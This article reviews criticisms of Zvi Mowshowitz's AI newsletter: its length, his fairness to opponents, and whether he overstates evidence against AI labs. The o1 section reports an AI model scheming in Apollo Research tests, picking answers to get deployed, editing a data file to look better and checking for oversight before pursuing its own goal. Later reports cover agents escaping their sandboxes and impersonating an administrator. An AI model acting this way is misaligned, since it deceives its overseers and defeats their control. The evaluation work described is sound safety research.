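# Criticisms of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI writing and his replies

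## What does Mowshowitz write about AI, and is it too long?

Zvi Mowshowitz is a writer in New York who publishes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He calls it primarily a blog about AI, though he also covers housing, education, medicine and games, and he considers himself a journalist. Each week he posts a numbered roundup ("AI #170", "AI #171") that collects and comments on the latest AI news and arguments. The whole newsletter is free to read. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, republishes his posts, and most of the detailed criticism of them is in the comments there.

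Mowshowitz thinks existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ends human control of the future, is large. In an August 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he disagreed with Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had written that even moderate prudence would probably make things go extremely well. Mowshowitz answered that even good odds would require far more than moderate prudence. He thought that even if people did everything basically right, the odds of a bad outcome would stay large without a kind of international cooperation that has little precedent.

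Mowshowitz otherwise broadly favours new technology, including today's AI. In *AI #170*, a roundup from late May 2026, he objected to Anthropic's ban on users under 18 and said he would want his own children using Claude, the company's chatbot, by 13 at the latest. He shares much of the liking for technology found among accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and whose online movement calls itself "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, but he disagrees with them about where AI is heading.

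### How he builds a roundup

Mowshowitz starts on Twitter, where he told The Cognitive Revolution he follows roughly 500 accounts and pursues the leads he finds there. Some accounts belong to people he disagrees with, whom he reads to keep himself honest. He then sorts the material under headings, many of them joke names he reuses every week ("They Took Our Jobs", "The Lighter Side"). Under each heading he pastes quotes, each preceded by the speaker's name, and replies directly below in anything from one word to several paragraphs.

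Mowshowitz says he fixes obvious typos in the quotations he uses, moves paragraph breaks and condenses for space, using an ellipsis where he has left something out. He does not mark most of the other changes, and he tells readers to check the original where it matters.

A short item in *AI #170* shows the procedure. A Google DeepMind system had just solved nine of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mowshowitz quotes a Twitter account reporting the news and the cost, a few hundred dollars per problem. He then quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asked for the average dollar value to society of a solved Erdős problem. Mowshowitz calls this a "Wrong Question", because the solutions matter mainly as evidence of what AI can do now and will be able to do later. He still answers it, using estimates he had asked Claude for. Claude guessed a median of $10,000 to $100,000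 and, because a few problems would be worth far more, an average of perhaps $1 million to $10 million. He also includes another person's estimate that the ten best tools to come out of Erdős's work have produced $20 billion to $50 billion of value over 70 years.

All of that takes fewer than 200 words. But *AI #170* has 33 headings, and many of them hold several such items.

### How long the posts are

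*AI #170* is about 85,000 characters long, or roughly 14,500 words, and *AI #123*, from July 2025, is almost exactly as long. *AI #143*, from November 2025, covers a week of several big model releases in about 19,000 words under 41 headings. These word counts are estimated from character counts and may include some reader comments. Reading 14,500 words takes about an hour at an ordinary speed. Listening takes longer, and the audio edition of *AI #100*, from January 2025, lasted 2 hours and 17 minutes, including spoken descriptions of the images, according to DWATV Podcast's *A Note from Your DWATV Audio Producer*.

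Both of the 14,500-word roundups came out in weeks that Mowshowitz described as slow for AI news, so that length is probably nearer the bottom of his range than the middle. When Mowshowitz (2026) warned readers of "an unusually large weekly post" in *AI #196* in late November, he was comparing it with weekly posts that were already long.

Mowshowitz's roundups on other subjects are much shorter than his AI weeklies. In *On Writing #3*, a 2026 collection of writing advice, he set a new ceiling of about 5,000 words for non-AI roundups and ended the post at around 4,800.

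Mowshowitz usually publishes five posts a week, including the roundup. He slowed down in May 2026 to rest and work on another project, but by August The Cognitive Revolution was again crediting him with "five-plus long posts a week". Even for his November vacation, he had posts queued up for the weekend (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). On December 3, he reported that he had returned to a full seven-day schedule and was still behind (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

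### What readers complain about

People who call this sort of writing too long can mean that it has too many words in total, that it has too many words per idea, or that readers have to hold too much in mind at once. A writer could fix any one of these problems without fixing the others.

The plainest complaint about total length concerns "Simple Rules of Law", an essay from before his AI coverage. A LessWrong reviewer considering it for a book of the forum's best posts had learned a lot from it. The reviewer's only objection was that, at 8,500 words, it would fill the equivalent of about 4% of the previous year's book and was probably worth a bit less than that. Mowshowitz promised to spend time shortening it if it was selected. He added that he had not rushed the essay, but had not tried to make it as short as possible either.

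By that measure an ordinary AI roundup is a good deal worse, although nobody has to fit one into a book.

Most critics who complain of too many words per idea are writing about someone other than Mowshowitz. In *Why is every rationalist blog post way too long?*, Wennerberg (2026) argues that bloggers in the community around LessWrong treat verbosity as a substitute for thoroughness, piling up detail and nuance when they should be questioning the one or two assumptions they started from. His examples are Scott Alexander, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern, and he does not mention Mowshowitz. A LessWrong post, *The low Information Density of Eliezer Yudkowsky & LessWrong*, makes a similar case against Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer whose essays shaped the forum, and against the forum as a whole.

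Mowshowitz turns up there only in a comment. One reader counted the words in the day's top ten LessWrong posts, got an average of 2,581, and added in brackets, "God damn it Zvi". Presumably one of his posts had raised the average. A single 14,500-word roundup would make up more than half the words in such a sample. The commenter was defending LessWrong, since the top posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, were slightly longer at 2,876 words. The commenter also conceded that word counts are a poor measure of whether a writer is being concise. The remark is a joke about length, and weak evidence that anyone finds Mowshowitz's writing lacking in substance.

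At least one reader thinks the opposite. In a friendly comment asking Mowshowitz to proofread for typos, this reader called his writing precise and "high-entropy", so tightly packed that one wrong word could make a thought much harder to digest.

(Correction to the sentence just above: it should read "Typos in a looser writer would do less damage.")

The roundups vary in how concise they are. The Hanson item wastes very little, but *AI #143* reprints three long answers in which Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, flatters Musk's physique, mind and parenting, all for one joke. Mowshowitz tells readers there that they can stop reading whenever it stops being funny.

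The complaint about memory also predates his AI coverage. A reader commenting on his essay "Slack" wrote that they had yet to enjoy reading a Zvi post, though the effort was usually worthwhile. The reader struggled to tell which words were jargon, which were filler and which had their ordinary meaning, and suggested that perhaps the writing did not allow for limited working memory. Two other commenters disagreed and found the posts easy to read, one of them largely because they had long known Mowshowitz in person.

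Mowshowitz thanked the critic and said the point about working memory was new to him. He guessed that other readers had the same trouble and asked for more detail so that he could fix it. He also said he was trying hard to keep things short, which made it harder to make the jargon clear.

### Why he writes at this length

Mowshowitz gives his fullest explanation in *On Writing #2* (November 2025). He first says that a good short piece takes him much more work per word than a long one, and often more work in total, because he struggles over every word of a 500- to 800-word article. He expects the best pieces to be either very short or very long, and he thinks that once a writer has chosen to go long, it is better to include everything.

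He also argues that some passages have to be there even though he expects most readers to skip them, just as a film needs a scene to make sense of its plot even if the audience would happily miss it. The justification and detail show that he has done the work, which lets him state the conclusion briefly.

Mowshowitz believes that most people reached by a successful post never read it, but get its ideas from others who quote or repackage them. In *On Writing #3*, he says he has fewer subscribers than he could because he does not try to maximize them, and that he aims to bring "key things to the key people who will act on that".

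This defence is reasonable for a reference work aimed at specialists, but it is weaker for an ordinary subscriber, who has to decide alone what to read.

### What his remedies fix

Most of the remedies help readers choose what to read. Every roundup opens with a table of contents, a one-line gloss on each heading, and bold type for what he considers most important. He also tells readers which posts they can skip. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) described his post on OpenAI's updated behaviour rules as "for diehards only", and "You Better Mechanize" has its own skip notice. These aids largely resolve the complaint about total length for readers willing to read 2,000 words and skip the other 12,000.

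Splitting the roundups helps less, because each email is shorter but anyone who wants the whole week's coverage still has the same amount to read. Mowshowitz published *AI #131* in two parts in August 2025 and was still dividing roundups in February 2026, as *AI #156 Part 1* shows. A month earlier, in *AI #151*, he had moved all news of Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork tools into separate posts.

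Mowshowitz has made his posts somewhat less dependent on what readers remember. Since 2026 he has run most finished posts through an AI model, which lists typos, doubtful facts and references it cannot interpret. One reader told him the posts felt strange without the typos. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that if the model cannot interpret a reference, the average reader won't understand it either. He clarifies the references an argument depends on and leaves others in as "Easter eggs" for people who have followed him for months or years. New readers therefore still find headings like "Against Against Sura", which makes sense only to someone who knows that week's debate.

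Mowshowitz has done least about the complaint that he uses too many words per idea. He asks the model to find errors, gaps, passages he could strengthen and points where it disagrees, but he did not mention asking it what to cut.

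## Does he quote and read his opponents fairly?

People object more to Mowshowitz's summaries of his opponents than to his quotations, and shorter roundups would force him to summarize more and quote less. Critics who call him unfair could mean that he misquotes people by leaving out words in a way that changes the meaning, that he attributes views to people who reject them, or that he treats his opponents' hostile tone as their argument. In four disputes, one from 2023 and three from 2025, he misquoted almost nothing, misattributed some views and paid a lot of attention to tone.

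### Does Beff Jezos accept human extinction?

In December 2023, Forbes used voice matching to identify "Based Beff Jezos", the pseudonymous founder of e/acc. Mowshowitz condemned Forbes, then published "Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists" as a reference point in case Jezos kept coming up. One of its headings is "Beff Jezos Advocates Actions He Thinks Would Probably Kill Everyone". Mowshowitz wrote that Jezos had outright said he was fine with this outcome and believed it would be good. Mowshowitz was "rather confident" Jezos would call the description accurate.

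That is two claims. Jezos might expect his programme to kill everyone, or he might only be willing to accept it if humans were replaced.

Mowshowitz relied on Yudkowsky's comments, which he reprinted in full. Yudkowsky thought he and Jezos agreed about which actions would cause which outcomes, and disagreed only about whether the outcome was terrible or good. Mowshowitz said he understood it the same way.

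Three people objected in the LessWrong comments, one of them at second hand. The first complained of "a great deal of incuriosity" about Jezos's views and too much time spent on what Yudkowsky thinks Jezos thinks, and quoted the e/acc manifesto, which professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". According to the manifesto, consciousness will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars, and nobody need worry about "zombie" superintelligences, which think without being conscious, because conscious ones will outcompete them. The commenter called the charge that Jezos doesn't care about consciousness "literally entirely false". Another commenter read the same passages, told Mowshowitz he seemed to have the position wrong, and attributed this to the tone of the whole debate.

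The second-hand objection came from a commenter's friend, and the commenter didn't agree with it. The friend described e/acc as a belief in "alignment by default". The friend argued that people who trust markets to align AI, meaning to get it to pursue the goals its makers intend, don't expect faster AI to kill anyone, because killing everyone would be an enormous economic loss. According to the friend, Jezos himself had said he didn't expect it, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less, but the friend gave no quotation.

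The manifesto is good evidence that Jezos values consciousness. Mowshowitz himself doesn't quite deny it, though he did write that the future Jezos wants "would not provide anything that I value".

The manifesto passages don't settle whether Jezos accepts human extinction. They fit the view of someone who cares a great deal about consciousness but doesn't mind if humans stop having it, but they also fit a future in which people upload their minds to computers and carry on. They contain no prediction that acceleration will probably kill everyone. If the friend is right about what Jezos said, then Jezos and Yudkowsky do disagree about what will happen, and Mowshowitz's heading attributes to Jezos an expectation he rejects. The weaker claim, that Jezos would accept the replacement of biological humans, has better support.

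Another commenter blamed Jezos, who "deliberately obscures any actual point he has with layers of irony and nonsense technobabble". The commenter has a point, but if Jezos is that hard to read, Mowshowitz had less reason to be confident in his reading. Asking Jezos what he meant might not have helped, since he had just refused to debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and accused Patel of crypto grift, and had earlier backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher.

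Mowshowitz did limit the charge to Jezos. He cited surveys in which perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the extreme view. He thought most of the others held one of several more reasonable positions, and he urged them to state that position without the label. On December 7 he expanded his list of the positions grouped under the label. But he also called e/acc the pro-technology version of "Lawful Stupid", which is harsh toward the people who use the label but don't endorse the extreme view.

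### John Pressman's book review

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Mowshowitz collected and answered many reviews of the book, including *jdp reviews iabied* by John Pressman, who writes about alignment as jdp.

Pressman opened by saying it was "fairly obvious" that an "alignment winter" had set in, meaning that people were turning away from the problem. One of the three causes he gave was that many people now half-believed alignment was solved, because researchers had made progress on a narrower problem called value loading. Value loading means getting an AI to represent human values and act on them before it becomes superintelligent, and Pressman wrote that this problem "has basically been solved". He then explained why that does not solve alignment. An AI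 with a merely human sense of what is good cannot tell whether a superintelligent planner's plan is good or only looks good. Its sense of what is good would have to become superhuman too, and nobody knows how to extend human values that far.

Mowshowitz correctly reported that Pressman agreed with most of the book's individual statements, disagreed with its thesis and thought the book was "okay". He also wrote that Pressman presented many doubtful claims as "obvious", showed "a lot of personal animus" in the review and made his case "in a hostile and esoteric manner". According to Mowshowitz, Pressman believes that the problems of alignment are much easier than the book claims, including that we have 'solved the human values loading problem', but that we are still on course to fail.

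The words inside those quotation marks are not in the review. The paraphrase omits "basically" and Pressman's restriction of his claim to the problem as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described it in 2014. Pressman used the word "obvious" for the alignment winter and for the way powerful institutions would give safety work a lower priority after Donald Trump's re-election. He did not use it for value loading. Mowshowitz also left out most of Pressman's praise, which was that Yudkowsky had dropped his worst rhetoric and that the words "paperclip" and "mesaoptimizer" never appear in the book.

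Mowshowitz often puts his own paraphrases in single quotation marks, as regular readers probably know. But he also uses them for exact words and titles, so a newcomer can't tell which is which.

Pressman protested in the comments, and Mowshowitz answered most of his points.

| Pressman's protest | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| The summary was angrier than the others, though the review was nicer than most people expected. | He had felt frustrated more than angry, and had read the review itself as angry and hostile. |
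| His case is not "hostile and esoteric". He has mostly not written it down, because he has very high standards for doing so. | That may be part of what is esoteric, since a lot of what the argument depends on goes unsaid. |
| The review says that people wrongly believe alignment is solved. | It also says value loading is solved, and he doesn't think that is true. |
| The review praises the book for dropping bad rhetoric. | Yes. |
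| The review spends one paragraph on style and moves on. | "Truly appalling" editorial choices is very strong language. |
| The review ends by repeating that the book is "kinda bad". | He had read "OK" as better than "kinda bad". |
| Mowshowitz could just ask him. | He expected a painful, slow and frustrating exchange. |

Mowshowitz began his reply by conceding that the summary was "a miss in at least some ways, which is on me". He also noticed that he had treated the opening claims about the alignment winter as central when Pressman did not. The main fault is tone, because he had read the opening as a series of attacks on other people's status, and that reading shaped what he reported of the rest. The summary also contains a smaller misattribution about value loading.

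The review is partly to blame. Another reader had to reread part of it to understand it fully, and guessed that Mowshowitz had read it quickly and made the same mistake. Pressman later wrote that "solved" was probably an overstatement, which he blamed on frustration with people who act as though there has been hardly any progress.

Pressman's suspicion that Mowshowitz had singled him out is harder to support. In the same post, Mowshowitz wrote that Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on a trust that oversees Anthropic, had made a clearly false statement and "must know this", which is a much harsher charge than "esoteric". Mowshowitz also warmly thanked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called the book deeply flawed, for concentrating on what mattered.

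Mowshowitz explained that weak reviews mostly don't make him angry, because he expects nothing better from the people who write them. Only one review had angered him, and it came from someone he thought more of. He has worked on his temper and no longer gets mad at David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, though he still sometimes gets mad at having to write about him again. He told Pressman that his frustration was a sign of respect, and that he would have ignored the same complaint from nearly all the other reviewers. A commenter in a different LessWrong thread named him among several prolific writers who frequently snap back at people, and thought almost everyone who posts a lot ends up doing it.

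He also explained why he had not asked Pressman what he meant: he had found earlier attempts to understand him so frustrating that he had mostly stopped trying when a statement didn't make sense at once. He was similarly reluctant to engage with the circle around Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies the stranger behaviour of language models, because he expected people to lecture him, yell at him and downvote him. He said this made him sad because he was curious about their work, and he acknowledged that avoiding them might be a mistake.

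Mowshowitz reads plenty of opponents, but by his own account he avoids conversation with some of those who know most about how current models behave. This is a real gap, because his work depends on answering people. He also said that he didn't reliably read LessWrong comments, even on his own posts, and that a direct message or email was a better way to reach him. Some objections in the comments may go unanswered because he never saw them.

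### Tyler Cowen and peer review

AI 2027, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. It came with a statistical model of when AI would outperform human programmers. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of that model. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the critique under the title "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and said it vindicated his long-held view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling".

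Mowshowitz quoted this in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* and called it absurd. He argued that titotal's critique was already the peer review. The forecasters had published their work, a qualified stranger had found mistakes in it, and they were revising it.

One commenter under the LessWrong copy thought Mowshowitz had missed the point of journals. The commenter argued that an editor independent of the authors chooses anonymous reviewers, and the authors have to deal with the errors before anyone else reads the work. Most people who saw the forecast would never see titotal's critique. They would see pages of supplementary analysis and assume the authors knew what they were doing. The commenter added that journal review doesn't stop anyone from publishing another critique afterwards.

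In the same thread, one of the forecast's authors wrote that the timelines model got perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team had sent the model to everyone who saw the later drafts, but the author thought almost none of them had looked at it, and nobody had raised titotal's criticisms. A referee assigned to check the model might have raised them. The commenter admitted that journals are frustratingly slow, which matters for a forecast about the next two years.

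Mowshowitz quoted Cowen accurately and did not attribute to him a view he rejects. "Traditional peer review" normally means review by a journal, and readers can compare Cowen's words with Mowshowitz's reply. But Mowshowitz fails to answer the best argument for Cowen's position.

He was less careful with titotal, who had been "originally happy to dismiss this work" and wait for the predictions to fail, but reconsidered as the scenario kept spreading. Mowshowitz took this to mean that titotal hadn't looked at any of it before a video about it got millions of views, but titotal didn't say that. He also listed titotal's recent headlines, several of them sceptical about AI, and said he wasn't claiming titotal had an axe to grind, "but it is what it is".

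This came just after he had complained that titotal's title was needlessly hostile because it called the model "bad". A commenter called that complaint an "isolated demand for rigor", since AI 2027 had also been trying to change what people took seriously. Someone who had worked on AI 2027 disagreed. After another reader explained why LessWrong writers avoid such titles, the first commenter partly changed their mind but remained lukewarm about applying the rule here. Mowshowitz had himself printed AI researcher Neel Nanda's defence of the title. He also thanked titotal repeatedly and accepted several of the criticisms, including that the model needed more uncertainty in nearly all its inputs.

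Mowshowitz also misreads people on his own side. In the same post, he wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 because of events since the scenario was published. Kokotajlo replied that he had moved it before publication, when it was too late to rewrite the scenario.

### The Mechanize podcast

Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do people's jobs. Two of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, explained their thinking on Patel's podcast in 2025. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz called his response "in large part a collection of mini-rants", said he fully owned that, and told most readers to skip most of it.

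He also ran summary and commentary together this time, whereas his numbered notes on earlier Patel podcasts had kept them apart. He asked readers which format they preferred, and one said the new version was quicker to read. It is also harder to check, because he gives time stamps for only three passages in a recording more than two hours long, and his paraphrases often turn into replies halfway through a paragraph.

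The 44:40 time stamp marks the claim that a lack of good reasoning is not a bottleneck on the economy. Mowshowitz calls this patently absurd. Within two paragraphs he is attacking the "zombie idea" that reasoning and intelligence don't matter at all, and asking "Why all this intelligence denialism?" That is a different claim, since a person could think that more reasoning would be useful and still expect shortages of equipment, data or energy to limit growth first. Besiroglu and Erdil also thought AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year, which is hard to reconcile with thinking intelligence is worthless.

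Later Erdil says he sees no evidence that AI systems will become misaligned once they are superintelligent. Patel replies that there is "some evidence that they're good boys", and Erdil says there is more than some. Mowshowitz criticizes the phrase "good boys" and asks how anyone could run an AI safety organization and understand so little. The phrase was Patel's, although Erdil accepted it and went further. The exchange appears directly above Mowshowitz's reply, so readers can check who said what.

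The phrase "AI safety organization" is more of a problem. Mowshowitz applies it to Epoch AI, the research group the founders had left, as though the matter were settled, even though he had shown earlier in the post that it was disputed. He quotes Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who reports that Besiroglu disputes the description of the founders as part of the AI safety community. Another person he quotes had known all three for years and said they had never seemed especially pro-safety, but Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought they had clearly communicated safety priorities.

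The post is fairer about the main disagreement. Mowshowitz says that everything depends on how soon superintelligence arrives, which the founders put no earlier than 2045, and he grants that if they are right, speeding up ordinary automation could make sense. He praises several of their points, including Erdil's distinction between how fast an economy grows and how large it can eventually get. He also concludes that starting the company was natural given what they believe. That November, the founders made their own case against AI-risk arguments in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

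### Cut and missing quotations

Nobody in these four disputes accuses Mowshowitz of cutting their words to change the meaning, so there is little documented evidence that he quotes selectively. This is only mildly reassuring, because he quotes dozens of people in an ordinary week, and anyone who felt misquoted might complain on Twitter, in private, or not at all.

In the nearest example, a small one, Mowshowitz wrote that Pressman "agrees" his objection to the book's parables is a style issue. Pressman had called it "technically" a style issue, but said in the same sentence that style is the entire point of a popular book, so it was fair to criticize. Without the second half, Pressman seems to concede that the objection is minor.

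It is harder to check whether Mowshowitz quotes his opponents fairly when a republished copy has lost its quotations. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, he explained that one post lost its block quotes when he moved it from Substack to Google Docs for comments and then pasted it back. He restored them by hand. In another comment he said he still had no good solution, and gave anyone full permission to make "text-quote-included versions" of his posts. That wording suggests a slightly different problem, perhaps quotations posted as pictures of tweets, which readers cannot search or copy.

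Mowshowitz writes his reply directly under each quotation, so a copy of a post that drops the quotations shows only his side of the argument. If the copy keeps the quotations but loses their indentation, an opponent's sentences look like his. One reader of the Jezos post was briefly confused by a quotation from the writer Mike Solana that Mowshowitz had run into his own paragraph, and asked him to format it like the others. A copy of that post without any quotations would be worse, because readers couldn't see which statements he meant when he assured them that Jezos would consider "these statements" accurate.

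## Does he overstate the evidence against AI models and labs?

Mowshowitz also writes at length about the safety test results that AI companies publish with new models, and some readers think he makes them sound worse than they are. The best-documented dispute is over "GPT-o1", his September 2024 post on OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answers.

### What Apollo Research tested

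OpenAI had several outside groups test o1. One of them, Apollo Research, looked for scheming, which means an AI system hiding its aims from people to pursue a goal they did not intend. In a kind of role-play, Apollo gave the model a goal in its instructions, placed it in a made-up workplace whose "developers" wanted something else, and watched what it did.

The model sometimes acted deceptively. In one run, its goal was to maximize economic growth, and it picked the answer that would get it deployed, explicitly giving that as its reason in its written reasoning. In another, it edited a data file to make its action look better to the developers. An earlier version with less safety training found a memo saying it was designed to put profits first, then checked for signs of oversight before pursuing its own goal.

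A test like this shows whether a model can scheme when the prompt gives it a reason to. This is useful because a model that fails even then is unlikely to manage it unprompted. But the test is weak evidence of how often the model would scheme without such a prompt. Stein-Perlman (2024) noted in *OpenAI o1*, a September 12 post, that Apollo had prompted the model to misbehave and was testing "scheming capabilities, not propensity". Apollo itself said only that it believed o1-preview, the version OpenAI released first, had the "basic capabilities" for simple scheming.

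### What Mowshowitz made of it

Mowshowitz titled his section "Apollo's Red Teaming Finds Deceptive Alignment". Deceptive alignment means that a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, usually so that they will deploy it.

He did describe the set-up, writing that if you tell the AI it has a goal, it will scheme to achieve that goal. He asked whether the prompt was bait, since it had more or less told the model to be a schemer, and answered that plenty of people will give AIs goals in that sort of language. By the end of the post, however, he wrote that the alignment problems Yudkowsky had predicted were "here, and inevitable", did not require anything in particular to go wrong, and were "plain as day".

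Mowshowitz also described another finding more strongly in his summary than in his discussion of it. OpenAI's testers had seen o1 solve a security exercise in a way they had not intended. When Mowshowitz discussed this, he said that calling it a hack was "a stretch, for now", but in his closing list he described it as "willingness to break out of a virtual machine and to hijack the reward function".

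In the same post, he said OpenAI's internal figures on deceptive answers were mostly fine and that the company was counting too many ordinary mistakes as deception. He also said o1 probably wasn't capable enough for any of this to cause a catastrophe.

### The objection and his reply

The longest objection on LessWrong came from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Mowshowitz had listed deceiving its developers among o1's misdeeds. nostalgebraist replied that o1 had not deceived its actual developers, only fictional characters who, unlike OpenAI, could not rewrite the prompt or read the model's reasoning. The experiment tested what would happen if a model already had a bad goal and could hide its thinking, so the results could not show that such a model existed. nostalgebraist also said it would be equally wrong to gloat at "doomers" if a model behaved well in a role-play that told it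 to.

nostalgebraist also accused him of moving the goalposts. At first the danger was a model that lies about following its instructions. Once someone pointed to the prompt, the danger became a model that follows bad instructions faithfully.

At least four other commenters made a similar objection. One, a researcher who studies when scheming emerges naturally, found it "pretty annoying" when people talk about prompted cases as if they were natural ones, and worried that false alarms now would undercut real evidence later. Another asked how a single report could show that anything was inevitable. That would take something like an ablation, an experiment that removes one factor at a time to see whether the behaviour persists.

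In a reply included on the LessWrong page *All of Zvi's Comments + Replies*, Mowshowitz said his two statements did not conflict. He said a model like o1 will scheme, for or against the person giving the instructions, whenever doing so would help with the goal it is actually pursuing, which may or may not match the one in its instructions. He asked readers not to nitpick his wording, because he was only sketching the thought.

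Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, asked in what way that kind of scheming was "inevitable". If someone gives a model a goal and tells it not to be corrigible, meaning not to accept correction, and the model then resists correction, Turner would say something went wrong in the prompt. He took Apollo's comments to mean that o1 would not do this with a different prompt. LessWrong readers vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, and Mowshowitz's reply had scores of 17 for quality and minus 7 for agreement.

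The reply does deal with the charge of contradiction. A system that schemes for whatever goal it has could be dangerous both to its users and to everyone else. It does not deal with Turner's question, and another commenter's attempt to untangle the dispute helps to show why. Write S for "the model schemes" and G for "its developers and users have given it a good objective". Then the overall chance of scheming is

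P(S) = P(S | G) × P(G) + P(S | not G) × P(not G)

Apollo's test is mostly evidence about P(S | not G), the chance of scheming when the objective invites it. Mowshowitz argues that careless prompts will make P(not G) high, which is quite plausible. But his claim that the problems need nothing to go wrong is about P(S | G), the chance of scheming when the objective doesn't invite it, and Apollo's test gives almost no information about that. The commenter thought Mowshowitz cared only about P(S), the overall chance of scheming. Someone who replied wasn't sure Mowshowitz would accept this account of his view, but agreed that some people were failing to distinguish P(S) from P(S | G).

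He said that o1 is able to scheme, that many users will give such models reason to, and that companies should therefore treat them as schemers until proven otherwise. This is a sensible precaution, but he overstated the evidence by presenting it as something Apollo had found.

One critic said the test was evidence against the view that only an "unreasonably malicious" prompt could make a model deceive people. But the same critic called the o1 result an engineered toy version of a serious failure, and said Mowshowitz had skimmed over the contentious questions of whether real models will have such goals and whether the developers' countermeasures will fail.

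Later events have supported his prediction more than the evidence he gave for it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their closed environments and took unauthorized actions, in one case impersonating a wiki's administrator with a lookalike Cyrillic letter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes at OpenAI to May 2026 and the hacking of other companies to July.

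### Dario Amodei and Zach Robinson

One commenter also offered Mowshowitz a different reading of something said by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Mowshowitz could see how the commenter had reached it, but thought the position was unlikely to be right and unlikely to be what Amodei meant. He allowed that the commenter might be correct, in which case Amodei should be "a ton more explicit" and someone should tell him so. "Esotericism doesn't work so well here!" he wrote. He later made much the same complaint about Pressman. The exchange is too short to show who understood Amodei correctly.

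In October 2026 Amodei was much more explicit, in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion of computing deals, a revised safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the reply and reprinted it in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had answered publicly and at length.

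Mowshowitz's summary is mostly fair. He gives Amodei's own list of costly decisions, agrees that they were costly, and reports which of Calvin's points Amodei conceded. But he leaves out the argument that Amodei placed "at the core" of his answer. Amodei argues that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He calls this the "race to the top". Without it, Amodei's defence looks like a list of good deeds to weigh against Calvin's list of bad ones. Readers who go on to the full reply will find the argument, but Mowshowitz tells them it is "totally fine" to rely on his summary.

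He was much harsher about Zach Robinson, the member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust whom he accused of knowingly making a false statement. In September 2025, Robinson posted a Twitter thread criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz said the thread was all in "what reads as workshopped corporate speak" and wondered whether Robinson had read the book.

Some of this was deserved. Robinson complained that the book presents doom as a foregone conclusion, even though its title begins with "If". But Robinson also wrote that the evidence for imminent existential risk is "far from airtight", which is a claim about evidence, and many people agree with it. Mowshowitz said that, "contrary to the literal text", Robinson was really objecting to how confident the authors sounded. This is a guess about motive, but it may be right, since the other arguments he reports from the thread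 are largely about modesty and respectability.

He then went further, saying the thread "substantially lowers my estimate of Anthropic's likely behaviors". A few tweets about a book are weak evidence of what one trustee would do in a crisis, and even weaker evidence of what the company would do. The criticism that he overstates the evidence against labs seems right in this case.

### His reviews of Anthropic's models

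Mowshowitz is more careful with system cards, the long documents in which a lab reports its safety tests of a new model. Even in "GPT-o1", he praised OpenAI for rating the model a medium risk for persuasion, though he would not have strongly objected to a low rating. He took the rating as a sign that the company wasn't gaming its own rules.

In 2026 he reviewed three generations of Anthropic's most capable models: *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in June, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* in September and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. Anthropic's card for each generation says whether the model has crossed certain danger thresholds. The higher biology threshold, CB-2, concerns help with making novel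 chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Anthropic's judgement | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | CB-2 not crossed, but a close call | Probably crossed in the sense that matters |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | CB-2 not crossed | Improvement probably too small to cross it |
| Mythos 5.1 | Cannot automate AI research, and not close | Probably true, given how high the bar is |
| Mythos 5.1 | Close to the second tier for cyberattacks | Probably already there |
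| Mythos 5.1 | Second tier for influence campaigns not conclusively reached | Treat it as reached until someone shows otherwise |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | CB-2 not crossed | Agrees |
| Mythos 5.2 | Risk from misalignment is low | Tentatively agrees |
| Mythos 5.2 | Threshold for speeding up AI research not crossed | Strongly disagrees |

He agreed four times and disagreed four times, which doesn't suggest that he assumes the worst of every test. In November he quoted the evidence against alarm, including that no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility and that the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". But he expected someone to find a way around these failures eventually, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

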